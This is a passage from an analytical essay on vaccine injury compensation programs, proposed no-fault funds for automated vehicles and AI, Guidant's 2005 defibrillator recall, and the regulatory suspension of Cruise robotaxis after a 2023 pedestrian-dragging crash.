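Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), the Act aimed to stabilize the vaccine market, preserve public confidence and give families a quicker, less adversarial way to claim compensation.

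### How a claim works

Suppose an infant needs surgery for intussusception ten days after a first dose of rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer has already paid a 75-cent federal tax on the dose into a trust fund. The parents have three years to file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) review the child's medical records, and Justice Department lawyers present the government's position. One of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges, then decides the case.

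In an ordinary court, the parents would struggle to prove that the vaccine caused the obstruction, because some infants develop one without the vaccine. The program addresses this with the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries and the periods in which they must appear. Intussusception within 21 days of a rotavirus vaccine is on the list, so the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that for an unlisted injury, a family must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, which requires a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

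Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The award for a death is $250,000, which Congress has not raised since the 1980s. If it had kept up with inflation, it would now exceed $700,000. The fund usually pays the family's lawyer, even if the claim fails.

A family seeking more than $1,000 must go through the program before suing the manufacturer. If they accept the special master's judgment, they give up the right to sue. They can sue if they reject the judgment, or if they withdraw after 240 days without a decision. Hundreds of people who blame Merck's Gardasil vaccine for their illnesses have sued, most of them after going through the program. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a special master's finding that one lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions.

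The Supreme Court narrowed this option in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose in 1992, when she was six months old, and remained disabled. After a special master rejected their petition, her parents sued Wyeth, which had taken over the vaccine's maker, Lederle. They argued that Lederle should have sold a vaccine with a safer design. The 1986 Act protects manufacturers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a 6–2 majority, read this to cover any side effect that remains when a vaccine is properly made and carries proper warnings. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design was feasible, and that under the majority's reading nobody would make manufacturers keep improving their designs.

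Families can still sue over a badly made batch, such as Cutter's polio vaccine, and over some failures to warn. But they can no longer sue on the grounds that a vaccine, though better than nothing, was worse than an available alternative, a complaint that applied to airbags in 1996.

### Who gets paid

By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, about half. It had paid petitioners $5.0 billion and lawyers about $650 million. A decision takes two to three years on average, although Congress set a limit of 240 days.

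The typical claimant was once a disabled child but is now an adult. Adults made up 94 percent of recent petitioners, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025), and flu vaccine accounts for 62 percent of all successful petitions. Many claim for shoulder injuries, which were added to the table in 2017 and usually result from a badly placed needle. The average award has fallen accordingly, from about $780,000 in 1998 to $138,000 in 2025, and the success rate has risen to about 80 percent.

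These awards are a poor count of vaccine injuries. About 60 percent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, and many injured people probably never file a claim. Manufacturers distributed 167 million doses of rotavirus vaccine from 2006 to 2024, enough for at least 56 million infants. One extra case of intussusception per 100,000 infants, the low end of the estimates for the newer vaccines, would be about 560 cases. If half needed surgery, as with RotaShield, some 280 families could have qualified for payment. The program has compensated 67 of the rotavirus petitions filed in those years. This rough estimate suggests that the program has not paid most of the families it was meant to help, perhaps because parents don't connect the illness with the vaccine or have never heard of the program.

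### The Covid-19 program

People injured by Covid-19 vaccines must seek compensation through the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for emergencies such as pandemics and bioterrorism. It differs from the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in almost every way that matters to claimants.

| | Main vaccine program | Covid-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Three years from first symptoms | One year from the dose |
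| Who decides | Special master | HRSA staff |
| Presumed injuries | Listed in a table | None |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Not paid |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |

The Covid-19 figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and run to June 1, 2026. They include claims over treatments and other products, but about 78 percent of the claims filed allege harm from a vaccine. Only 60 claimants had received money by that date.

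Most refusals had nothing to do with whether the vaccine had caused an injury. HRSA rejected 2,944 claims because it never received the records it requested and 2,633 because they were filed late, together about three-quarters of all refusals. Of the claims decided on the medical evidence, 7 percent succeeded. That is still far below the main program's rate, probably in part because HRSA requires "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence that the product directly caused the injury. KFF found that 74 percent of the emergency program's payments, including those for earlier vaccines, were under $10,000, although one person with the clotting disorder that led to the Johnson & Johnson pause received $5.9 million.

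Congress designed this program for small emergencies, and it has worked poorly at the scale of hundreds of millions of doses. The program received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 related to the pandemic, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. The government gave manufacturers legal protection immediately but left most injured people with no realistic chance of payment.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

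Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025 after years of campaigning against vaccines, has called the main program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". The charge of inefficiency has some basis. Annual petitions rose 62 percent in the ten years to 2025, but the law still allows only eight special masters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would let people injured by Covid-19 vaccines use the main program. An earlier version would also have added special masters and raised the caps on awards.

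Kennedy's department plans a table of presumed injuries for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. According to AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups, the idea first appeared on the federal agenda in 2023 under President Biden, and the department scheduled its proposal for November 2026. Even Richard Hughes, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against Kennedy's other vaccine policies, said that a table would fit the system Congress designed (Epstein Becker Green, *Richard H. Hughes, IV, Quoted in STAT News on RFK Jr.’s Plan*). In October the department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

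The most heated dispute is over autism. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) reports that Andrew Downing, a Kennedy adviser, said in September 2025 that officials were considering how to "capture" autism cases within the program. Petitioners have separately asked Kennedy to add hundreds of injuries to the table. Supporters argue that the present list is too restrictive and leaves injured children without help. George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) reports that legal scholars consider the petition's evidence nowhere near enough to justify the change. The program examined more than 5,000 autism claims in the 2000s and found no evidence that vaccines were the cause.

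The cost of compensating autism could also end the program. *VICP works. That’s why trial lawyers want to destroy it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, quotes an estimate of nearly $100 billion in initial awards and $30 billion a year after that. The trust fund holds $4.66 billion and collects about $131 million a year in vaccine taxes. To raise $30 billion a year from the same number of doses, Congress would have to increase the tax from 75 cents to about $170.

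Removing vaccines from the program could do damage too. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against rotavirus and flu (Bloomberg Government, *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*, 2026). A federal court suspended the change in March. The program starts covering a vaccine after the CDC recommends it for routine use, so if the new schedule takes effect, it could give Kennedy grounds to drop those vaccines from the table. Families would then lose the easier route to payment, and manufacturers would lose their protection from lawsuits.

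### Fairness and the incentive to prevent injury

Compensation partly answers the complaint that a few people are harmed for everyone else's benefit. The invented product described earlier saves 92 lives on net among a million users but kills ten people. Charging each user $100 would provide $10 million for each of the ten families. Most users would probably accept that price for cutting their risk of death nearly in half. Without such a charge, defenders of the product can say only that the people who gain could afford to compensate those who lose. But money cannot restore a child's life, and the $250,000 paid for a vaccine death is a small amount for that loss.

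The drawback is that a manufacturer pays the same tax however many people its vaccine injures. The tax is 75 cents a dose whether the vaccine obstructs the bowel of one infant in 10,000 or harms one in ten million. According to ProPublica, Kennedy has long argued that the program removes any incentive to make safe products.

That goes too far. Wyeth lost its entire market for RotaShield within 14 months of approval, without any jury's involvement. The history of whooping-cough vaccines is more ambiguous. Japan began using a purified version with fewer side effects in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. American children had not received it as a result of the wave of lawsuits before 1986, and legal protection did not stop manufacturers from developing it, though it may have made the work less urgent. Immunity from the purified vaccine also fades sooner,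 so a jury would have found it hard to decide whether it was the better design.

Congress could keep compensation easy to get and restore some of manufacturers' incentive to make vaccines safer by charging each manufacturer according to the injuries its vaccines cause. Many American states do something similar with workers' compensation insurance, where employers with more injuries pay higher premiums.

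### Funds for automated vehicles and AI

Legal scholars have proposed no-fault funds for automated vehicles for more than a decade. Kevin Funkhouser's *Paving the Road Ahead* (2013) modeled its proposal on the vaccine program. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed that manufacturers finance a fund for everyone injured in the operation of highly automated vehicles, once these make up a quarter of registered vehicles. Victims would claim from the fund rather than sue. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead makes the insurer pay when a car driving itself causes an accident. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

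Proposals for other kinds of AI are vaguer. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a compensation fund, with limited liability for companies that contributed to the fund. The Commission later proposed rules that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but abandoned them in 2025. For medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) lists a no-fault system among several options.

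Causation is manageable for cars, because a crash has a time and place and the vehicle records what its sensors detected. A fund would still need a rule for cases such as a speeding driver who hits a stationary robotaxi. Diagnostic software is harder, because a patient whose tumor it missed was already ill and might have died anyway. With chatbots, an injury table could fail altogether. Intussusception caused by a rotavirus vaccine clusters in the days after a dose. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, often daily, so many will by coincidence harm themselves soon after a conversation. A fund that presumed causation from timing would pay for many deaths that chatbots didn't cause, while one that required individual proof might refuse claims as the Covid-19 program did.

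Deciding which injuries to cover is similarly difficult. Broken bones from a crash are easy to define and verify, but a worsened eating disorder or a decision to refuse treatment on a chatbot's advice is much harder, and either may develop over months of use alongside many other influences.

The fund would be easiest to finance for robotaxis. Cars 90 percent safer than the American average would be involved in about 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles, so even paying $10 million per death would cost only 1.2 cents a mile, not counting injuries. A levy that rose with each company's crash rate would preserve the incentive to improve, but to calculate that rate regulators would need mileage figures, which American rules do not yet require companies to report. For a chatbot, regulators might charge the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or both. If the developer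 has released the model for anyone to download, there may be no sale to tax and no record of use.

AI companies would also need a stronger case for legal protection than the fact that vaccine makers have it. Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986 after two of three manufacturers had left the DTP market and doctors had run short of vaccine. Lawsuits have not driven the leading chatbot developers out of business or caused a shortage of chatbots. The British law shows that a government can get money to victims quickly without giving manufacturers immunity.

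## The Guidant defibrillator recall of 2005

A compensation fund pays people after a product has injured them, but they need to know about the danger beforehand to protect themselves. In 2002 the Guidant Corporation, an American maker of heart devices, found that one of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit when a patient needed it. The company corrected new units but did not tell doctors or patients about the flaw for three years. It argued that failures were rare and that replacement surgery would be riskier than the flaw. It was probably right about the surgery for most patients, but that did not justify withholding the information from them and their doctors.

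### What a defibrillator does

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a sealed, battery-powered unit that surgeons place under the skin below the collarbone and connect to the heart by wires called leads. It monitors the heartbeat and delivers an electric shock if it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. Without the shock, the patient can die within minutes.

ICDs cut total deaths by 20 to 30 percent in most large trials, according to the *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006). Guidant commissioned the panel of 12 outside experts after the recall. If 200 of 1,000 patients would die over several years without an ICD, the device would save 40 to 60 of them. A defect that disabled one unit in 400 would reduce that number by at most two or three, so patients would still be far better off with these ICDs than with none.

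A defibrillator that fails rarely injures the patient directly. If the patient dies, the cause is the heart condition, and the patient would have lived no longer without the device. An airbag that kills a child or a vaccine that obstructs an infant's bowel, by contrast, causes the harm itself. But defibrillator patients had undergone surgery to get this protection, and they believed they had it.

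### A flaw corrected only in new units

The FDA approved Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR in August 2000. In some units, the insulation around a high-voltage wire deteriorated. When the device discharged, current could jump to its metal case instead of reaching the heart, and could destroy the circuits needed for another shock. The FDA (2005) warned in July that the device gave no sign of impending failure and that no test could predict which units would fail.

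Guidant changed its manufacturing process in April 2002 to prevent the short circuit. Its engineers opened a formal investigation in May, after two failures, and the company added an insulating sleeve in November. However, it left the older units on the market. Myerburg and colleagues report that surgeons implanted about 4,000 of them over roughly the next year. Guidant had shipped 1,300 of these from its own stock, and the rest were already with sales representatives or hospitals. A patient might receive a corrected or an uncorrected unit, and the surgeon had no reason to check which it was.

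Guidant reported individual failures to the FDA, as the law required. But the agency's public database held more than 20,000 reports on pacemakers and defibrillators, and doctors would have struggled to find a pattern in it. In August 2003, Guidant also told the FDA that the November change had left device performance "unaffected". The company later admitted in court that this was false.

By November 2004 the engineers had counted 21 failures, but senior managers knew little about them. The chief medical officer of Guidant's heart-rhythm business had learned of the problem that March, in a casual conversation with a sales representative at a conference. Company policy was to notify doctors if a device performed worse than expected, or if the company had advice that would improve patients' outcomes. The Prizm 2 DR was performing better than expected overall, so its potentially fatal defect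 did not trigger a warning. By late 2005, about 0.3 percent of the 43,000 units implanted in the United States had failed for any reason, compared with 2 percent of its predecessor and over 3 percent of an older model from Medtronic, a competitor. The older models had had more time to fail, but the Prizm 2 DR was reliable by the standards of its industry.

A second Guidant device, the Contak Renewal, had a similar flaw. In mid-2004 a doctor in Spain tested a patient's Renewal and saw a warning that suggested a fault in the leads. He checked the leads, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. About a week later, on July 2, the device failed and the patient died. Guidant stopped shipping the Renewal in August 2004 but continued to sell units already in the field. In January 2005 a company committee considered withdrawing those units. It recorded, as one argument for waiting, that surgeons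 would have implanted nearly all the old units by the time the statistics were conclusive, making a recall before implantation "moot".

### Joshua Oukrop's death and the recall

In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old college student with a congenital heart condition, died while mountain biking. His defibrillator, a Guidant Prizm 2 DR, had short-circuited. American Medical News (2005) credits his cardiologist, Barry Maron, with discovering what Guidant knew about the problem. Maron worked with Robert Hauser, who had also treated Oukrop and had once been president of the company that became Guidant's defibrillator business. They urged Guidant to warn doctors. When it declined, they took the case to the New York Times.

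Guidant's senior committee for product problems met about the flaw only when the newspaper was about to publish. The company wrote to doctors on May 23, disclosing 26 failures and advising against routine replacement. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reports that Guidant recalled about 29,000 defibrillators of three models on June 17 at the FDA's urging. The FDA placed the recall of the Prizm 2 DR and the Renewal in its most serious class.

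The word "recall" was misleading for implanted devices. Guidant did not recommend removing working units, and the FDA left that decision to patients and their doctors. Guidant's U.S. sales of heart-rhythm products were 29 percent lower that summer than a year earlier.

The later criminal charges covered Guidant's reporting to the FDA but not its silence toward patients. In February 2010, prosecutors charged the company with two misdemeanors, for filing a false report on the Prizm 2 DR in 2003 and for failing to notify the FDA promptly of a correction to the Renewal's instructions in March 2005. Guidant pleaded guilty in April and agreed to pay $296 million. Maron and Hauser wrote to the judge, Donovan Frank, that the penalty would fall entirely on the shareholders of Boston Scientific, which had bought Guidant in 2006.

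Frank rejected the agreement, mainly because it did not put the company on probation. He also concluded that the two offenses had no direct victims (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2010). The false report, for instance, concerned a change that had made the device safer, and no evidence showed that the report itself had hurt anyone. In January 2011 he imposed the agreement's financial penalty and added three years' probation.

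### Testing Guidant's defense

By December 2005, Guidant knew of 32 short circuits among roughly 26,000 Prizm 2 DRs built before the April 2002 change, a rate of 0.12 percent. Two of the patients had died, according to an FDA update (2005). These counts include only known failures, so the true numbers were probably higher. The company projected that 0.10 to 0.24 percent of the units still in patients would fail.

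The best early evidence on the danger of replacement came from Canada. In *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006), Gould, Krahn and colleagues surveyed 17 hospitals where 2,915 patients had ICDs subject to safety notices. Doctors had replaced the devices in 533 patients, 43 of whom (8.1 percent) had complications over an average follow-up of less than three months. Thirty-one needed another operation, and two died after surgeons removed infected devices. Three of the 2,915 devices had malfunctioned because of the flaws described in the notices, and those malfunctions harmed no patients.

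About 14,000 of the early Prizm 2 DRs were still in patients at the end of August 2005. At the Canadian rates, replacing all of them would have led to about 800 repeat operations and 50 deaths. By Guidant's projection, leaving them in place would have led to 14 to 34 failures. Even if every failure had been fatal, fewer patients would have died than from replacement. If failures had been fatal as often as among the first 32, one or two patients would have died.

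The estimate of 50 deaths is very uncertain because it is based on only two cases. The true death rate from replacement could plausibly have been between 0.05 and 1.3 percent. Some hospitals also had far fewer complications. FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006) describes one where 1.24 percent of replacements led to major complications, about a fifth of the Canadian rate.

A fuller model also gave little reason to replace most devices. Gula, Massel and colleagues (2007) estimated in *Survival rates as a guide to implanted cardioverter-defibrillator replacement strategies* that 60.4 percent of patients would survive five years with replacement and 60.7 percent without it, a difference too small to matter. Replacement improved survival at seven years only if at least 1.8 percent of devices failed each year. The model took its starting figures from the same Canadian patients, so it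 does not independently confirm the earlier result.

Guidant was also right to expect that many doctors would replace the devices anyway. Myerburg and colleagues cite a survey of 37 doctors, who removed an average of 24 to 39 percent of the recalled devices, depending on the model. Patient Care Online describes a European survey in which individual doctors had replaced anywhere from none to all of the affected devices.

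Another of Guidant's 2005 recalls shows how a hurried remedy can do more harm than the original fault. A memory error could leave some of its defibrillators stuck in one function. Guidant had confirmed two cases when it told doctors to change a setting, but in some devices the new setting could trigger the error. None of the 33 failures confirmed by January 2006 was fatal, but 30 were related to that instruction.

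### Which patients gained from replacement

The averages conceal large differences between patients. The Prizm 2 DR short-circuited when it tried to deliver a shock, so the flaw mattered most to people who were likely to need one. A simple calculation gives a rough dividing line:

risk of keeping the device = chance that it is defective × chance of needing a life-saving shock

Replacement lowers the risk of death if this figure is higher than the risk of dying from the surgery. Guidant's laboratory tests on returned devices provide an estimate of the chance of a defect. The tests provoked a short circuit in 19 of 3,279 early Prizm 2 DRs (0.58 percent) and 25 of 2,063 Renewals (1.21 percent). The table shows the chance of needing a life-saving shock, over the device's remaining life, above which replacement is worthwhile.

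| Device | If surgery kills 0.1% of patients | If surgery kills 0.38%, as in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Prizm 2 DR | 17% | 65% |
| Renewal | 8% | 31% |

If a patient's device has five years left and the yearly chance of a deadly rhythm is 2 percent, the chance of at least one in that time is about 10 percent. Replacement would then make sense only for a Renewal at a hospital with very safe surgery. At 5 percent a year, the five-year chance is 23 percent, which is enough to justify replacing either device at such a hospital but neither at the Canadian death rate. At 20 percent a year, the five-year chance is 67 percent, and replacement lowers the risk for both devices at both death rates, though only barely for a Prizm 2 DR at the Canadian rate.

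This calculation is biased toward replacement because it treats every failed shock as fatal and ignores the many patients who would die of something else first. It may also be skewed because the returned devices were not a random sample. Amin, Matchar and colleagues included more of these factors in *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (2006) and found a higher threshold. For most ICD patients, replacement was preferable only if the failure rate reached about 3 percent. The threshold fell to around 1 percent if surgery killed only one patient in 1,000, or if the patient's risk of a fatal rhythm was near 20 percent a year.

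The Prizm 2 DR's projected failure rate of at most 0.24 percent is well below both thresholds. Guidant's highest projection for the Renewal was 1.83 percent, which exceeds the lower threshold if the threshold refers to failures over the device's remaining life, but not if it refers to failures per year.

The threshold for replacement was much lower, at 0.3 percent, for people whose hearts depend on a pacemaker for every beat. Guidant recalled some older pacemakers in July 2005 because moisture could leak into them. By January 2006 it projected that 0.31 to 0.88 percent of those still in use would fail, so replacement, which Guidant had advised doctors to consider, was usually justified for patients who depended on them.

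Replacement therefore probably raised the risk of death for most people with a Prizm 2 DR. It may have lowered the risk for patients who were very likely to need a shock and had access to a hospital with a low complication rate. Doctors could identify those patients only if they knew about the flaw.

### Keeping a device in use and concealing its flaw

Guidant's defense supports leaving most of the implanted devices in place, but not selling the uncorrected stock. Patients who did not yet have an ICD were going to have surgery anyway, so giving them a corrected unit would have added no surgical risk. On Guidant's own projection, about four to ten of the 4,000 old units would fail, and using them instead of corrected units had no medical benefit. Retrieving the old stock would have cost the company money and perhaps delayed some operations. As with airbags, once a safer design existed, it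 became the baseline for judging the old one.

The case for not telling doctors about the flaw is weaker than the case against replacing the devices, because doctors could use the information in other ways. The clearest example is the Spanish patient, whose doctor was looking for the fault in the wrong place. A doctor who knew that the warning could mean a short circuit inside the device might have replaced that one unit, without anyone operating on thousands of other patients. Myerburg and colleagues attribute this short circuit to a misplaced wire, while Guidant later told the court that the patient's death was the first reported from the Renewal's flaw, but on both accounts the fault was inside the device.

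Guidant could have disclosed the flaw in 2002 and advised doctors to leave most devices in place, as it did in 2005. Some patients would still have had unnecessary surgery. Canadian doctors replaced 18 percent of the affected devices, and two patients died. Disclosure can therefore lead to deaths, and a company that counted only deaths might reasonably conclude that withholding the information was safer.

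One good reply to that reasoning concerns consent. Patients agree to an implant based on what their doctors tell them about its risks, and Myerburg and colleagues argue that this consent must be updated when new risks emerge. A patient might accept a higher risk from surgery to avoid depending on a device with a known defect, or might prefer to keep the device. Guidant made that choice for about 26,000 people while it had a financial interest in the outcome.

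Secrecy also made the safety figures less reliable. Doctors who don't suspect a defect are less likely to examine a device after a patient's death, and they often learn of the death only after the burial. In June 2005, Guidant projected that 0.20 to 0.59 percent of Renewals would fail. By September, the projection had risen to between 0.72 and 1.83 percent. Known failures rose from 15 to 35 by December. Some of the increase came from aging devices, and doctors found four of the failures by deliberately triggering a shock. Still, the count that seemed to justify Guidant's silence may have been low partly because doctors didn't know to look for the defect.

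Frank wrote in his 2010 order that medical advances had inflated public expectations, and that many people therefore assume someone is to blame whenever a device fails. That may explain some of the reaction to Oukrop's death. But Myerburg and colleagues found that the failure to disclose had left doctors and patients with "a sense of betrayal", which a lower failure rate would not have prevented. Cruise, a robotaxi company, similarly lost regulators' trust in 2023 when it gave an incomplete account of a crash.

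### New guidance for doctors and manufacturers

In September 2005 the FDA, manufacturers, doctors and patient groups met in Washington to discuss how to handle defects in implanted heart devices. The meeting produced no formal recommendations, and its chairman called it a good first step, according to Healio's *ICD recalls should be handled better* (2005). *Focus Groups on Communicating Risks of ICDs and Pacemakers* found that doctors regarded manufacturers as potentially biased but preferred to hear about a recall from them rather than from the media. Some doctors wanted the FDA to decide the content and timing of warnings.

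In March 2006, Myerburg and colleagues advised Guidant to refer even a single failure to independent experts if it could kill or seriously injure a patient, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to recur in other devices. They rejected a fixed number of failures as the trigger for a warning. They also recommended that once the company had corrected a life-threatening defect, it should consider halting shipments of old units and retrieving those not yet implanted, and should tell doctors and patients about the units already in use. These rules would have covered the Prizm 2 DR in 2002, when its overall failure rate gave no cause for alarm.

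The Heart Rhythm Society, the field's main professional body, also called for independent committees in 2006. Its final recommendations that year discouraged the word "recall" for implanted devices, because patients may think it means the device must be removed. They advised doctors to weigh the likelihood and consequences of failure against the risk of surgery for each patient, and to consider monitoring alone for those who did not depend on pacing and had never needed a shock.

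Medtronic faced a similar decision in 2007 over fractures in its best-selling defibrillator lead, the Sprint Fidelis, which more than 268,000 patients had received. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors were reporting failures by March, and in October the company told doctors to stop implanting the lead and withdrew the remaining stock.

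## The suspension of Cruise robotaxis in 2023

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), run cars without a driver. Three weeks earlier, one of those cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the DMV, its main regulator, uninformed about the dragging for about ten days, compared with the three years that Guidant kept quiet about a dangerous defect. Cruise's driverless taxi service never recovered. The company had published figures suggesting that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers, but these were fairly good evidence only about minor collisions and almost none about severe ones. By late October, the DMV also no longer trusted Cruise to report what its cars had done.

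### The collision

Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman began crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the empty robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan driven by a human hit her there without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the driver fled.

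| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | Robotaxi starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | Robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | Robotaxi moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
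| 8.8 after | Robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

### Why the car moved again

Exponent traced the second movement to the software misjudging where the robotaxi had hit her. The robotaxi had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute, but the tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact. Just before the robotaxi reached her, its lidar (laser sensors) picked up only a raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software used this poor tracking data to place her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side impact.

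The difference mattered because Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane, clear of traffic, after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a better place to stop.

One of the car's side cameras had her legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the resistance as a malfunction. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

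Contractors in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have favored a quick pullover because the public had criticized it for stalled robotaxis blocking streets. If so, a design meant to reduce street blockages made a rarer problem much worse.

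Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided the robotaxi's first impact with her. Even a driver expecting a hazard takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment she landed would have prevented any contact. But it also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before she landed.

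Koopman objects that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison, sometimes excusing the car because a human would have been too slow and sometimes because the technology was immature. But even Exponent found that the car handled the dragging worse than a person would have, writing that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What Cruise told officials

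More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. In a meeting to prepare for the federal briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue". The staff nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions.

| Audience | What happened on October 3 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Poor connection during the video; nobody discussed the dragging |
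| Federal regulators (NHTSA) | Video cut out before the dragging; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon |
| DMV and highway patrol | Both sides dispute which footage played; nobody mentioned the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Saw the full video several times, asked about the movement and got answers |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call with no mention of the dragging |
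| Journalists | Saw a clip that ended around the impact; heard that the car "came to a complete stop" |

DMV officials say that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the rest from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, though it had not interviewed any regulators. It also thought the dispute didn't matter, because Cruise had plainly failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. Employees said they had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV didn't ask about it.

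Cruise then filed two written reports with NHTSA that omitted the dragging, although the instructions required "post-crash details". A paralegal drafted the first report and said he had not known about the dragging. A senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. Cruise included the dragging in a third report in November, after GM pressed it to.

### The grounds for suspension

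The California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for commercial service and one for testing without a driver. Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites two regulations for each permit, one to object to the car's behavior and the other to object to the company's conduct.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that pulling over had put the pedestrian at risk of further injury. It concluded that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. One crash was enough to support that conclusion because the cars shared a flaw. Cruise effectively conceded this in November, when it recalled all 950 of its driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car still after the crash. NHTSA's investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians,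 opened on October 16, provided some further evidence.

But the DMV gave no crash rate and made no comparison with human drivers. The regulation lets it suspend a permit when vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation", without specifying how safe they must be. On this ground alone, the DMV had good reason to keep the cars off the road until Cruise had fixed the fault and tested the repair, but little reason to keep them off much longer.

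The second ground for suspending commercial service was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV cited the company's silence at the October 3 meeting and argued that the omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. If Cruise did play the full video, a lawyer could dispute whether its silence was misrepresentation. The DMV's practical concern is harder to dispute, because the agency depended on Cruise for the facts of any crash.

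This second ground probably weighed more heavily. The DMV received the full video on October 13 but waited 11 days to suspend the permits. It would probably have acted sooner if it had seen the cars mainly as an immediate danger. The day before the suspension, a consultant told Cruise that, according to the governor's office, the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, KQED reported.

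### Investigations, penalties and GM's exit

Cruise halted driverless service across the country within days. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors for its January 2024 report. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise accepted the findings and promised to win back public trust. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research center, objected to talk of "restoring" trust because such talk confuses being trusted with being trustworthy.

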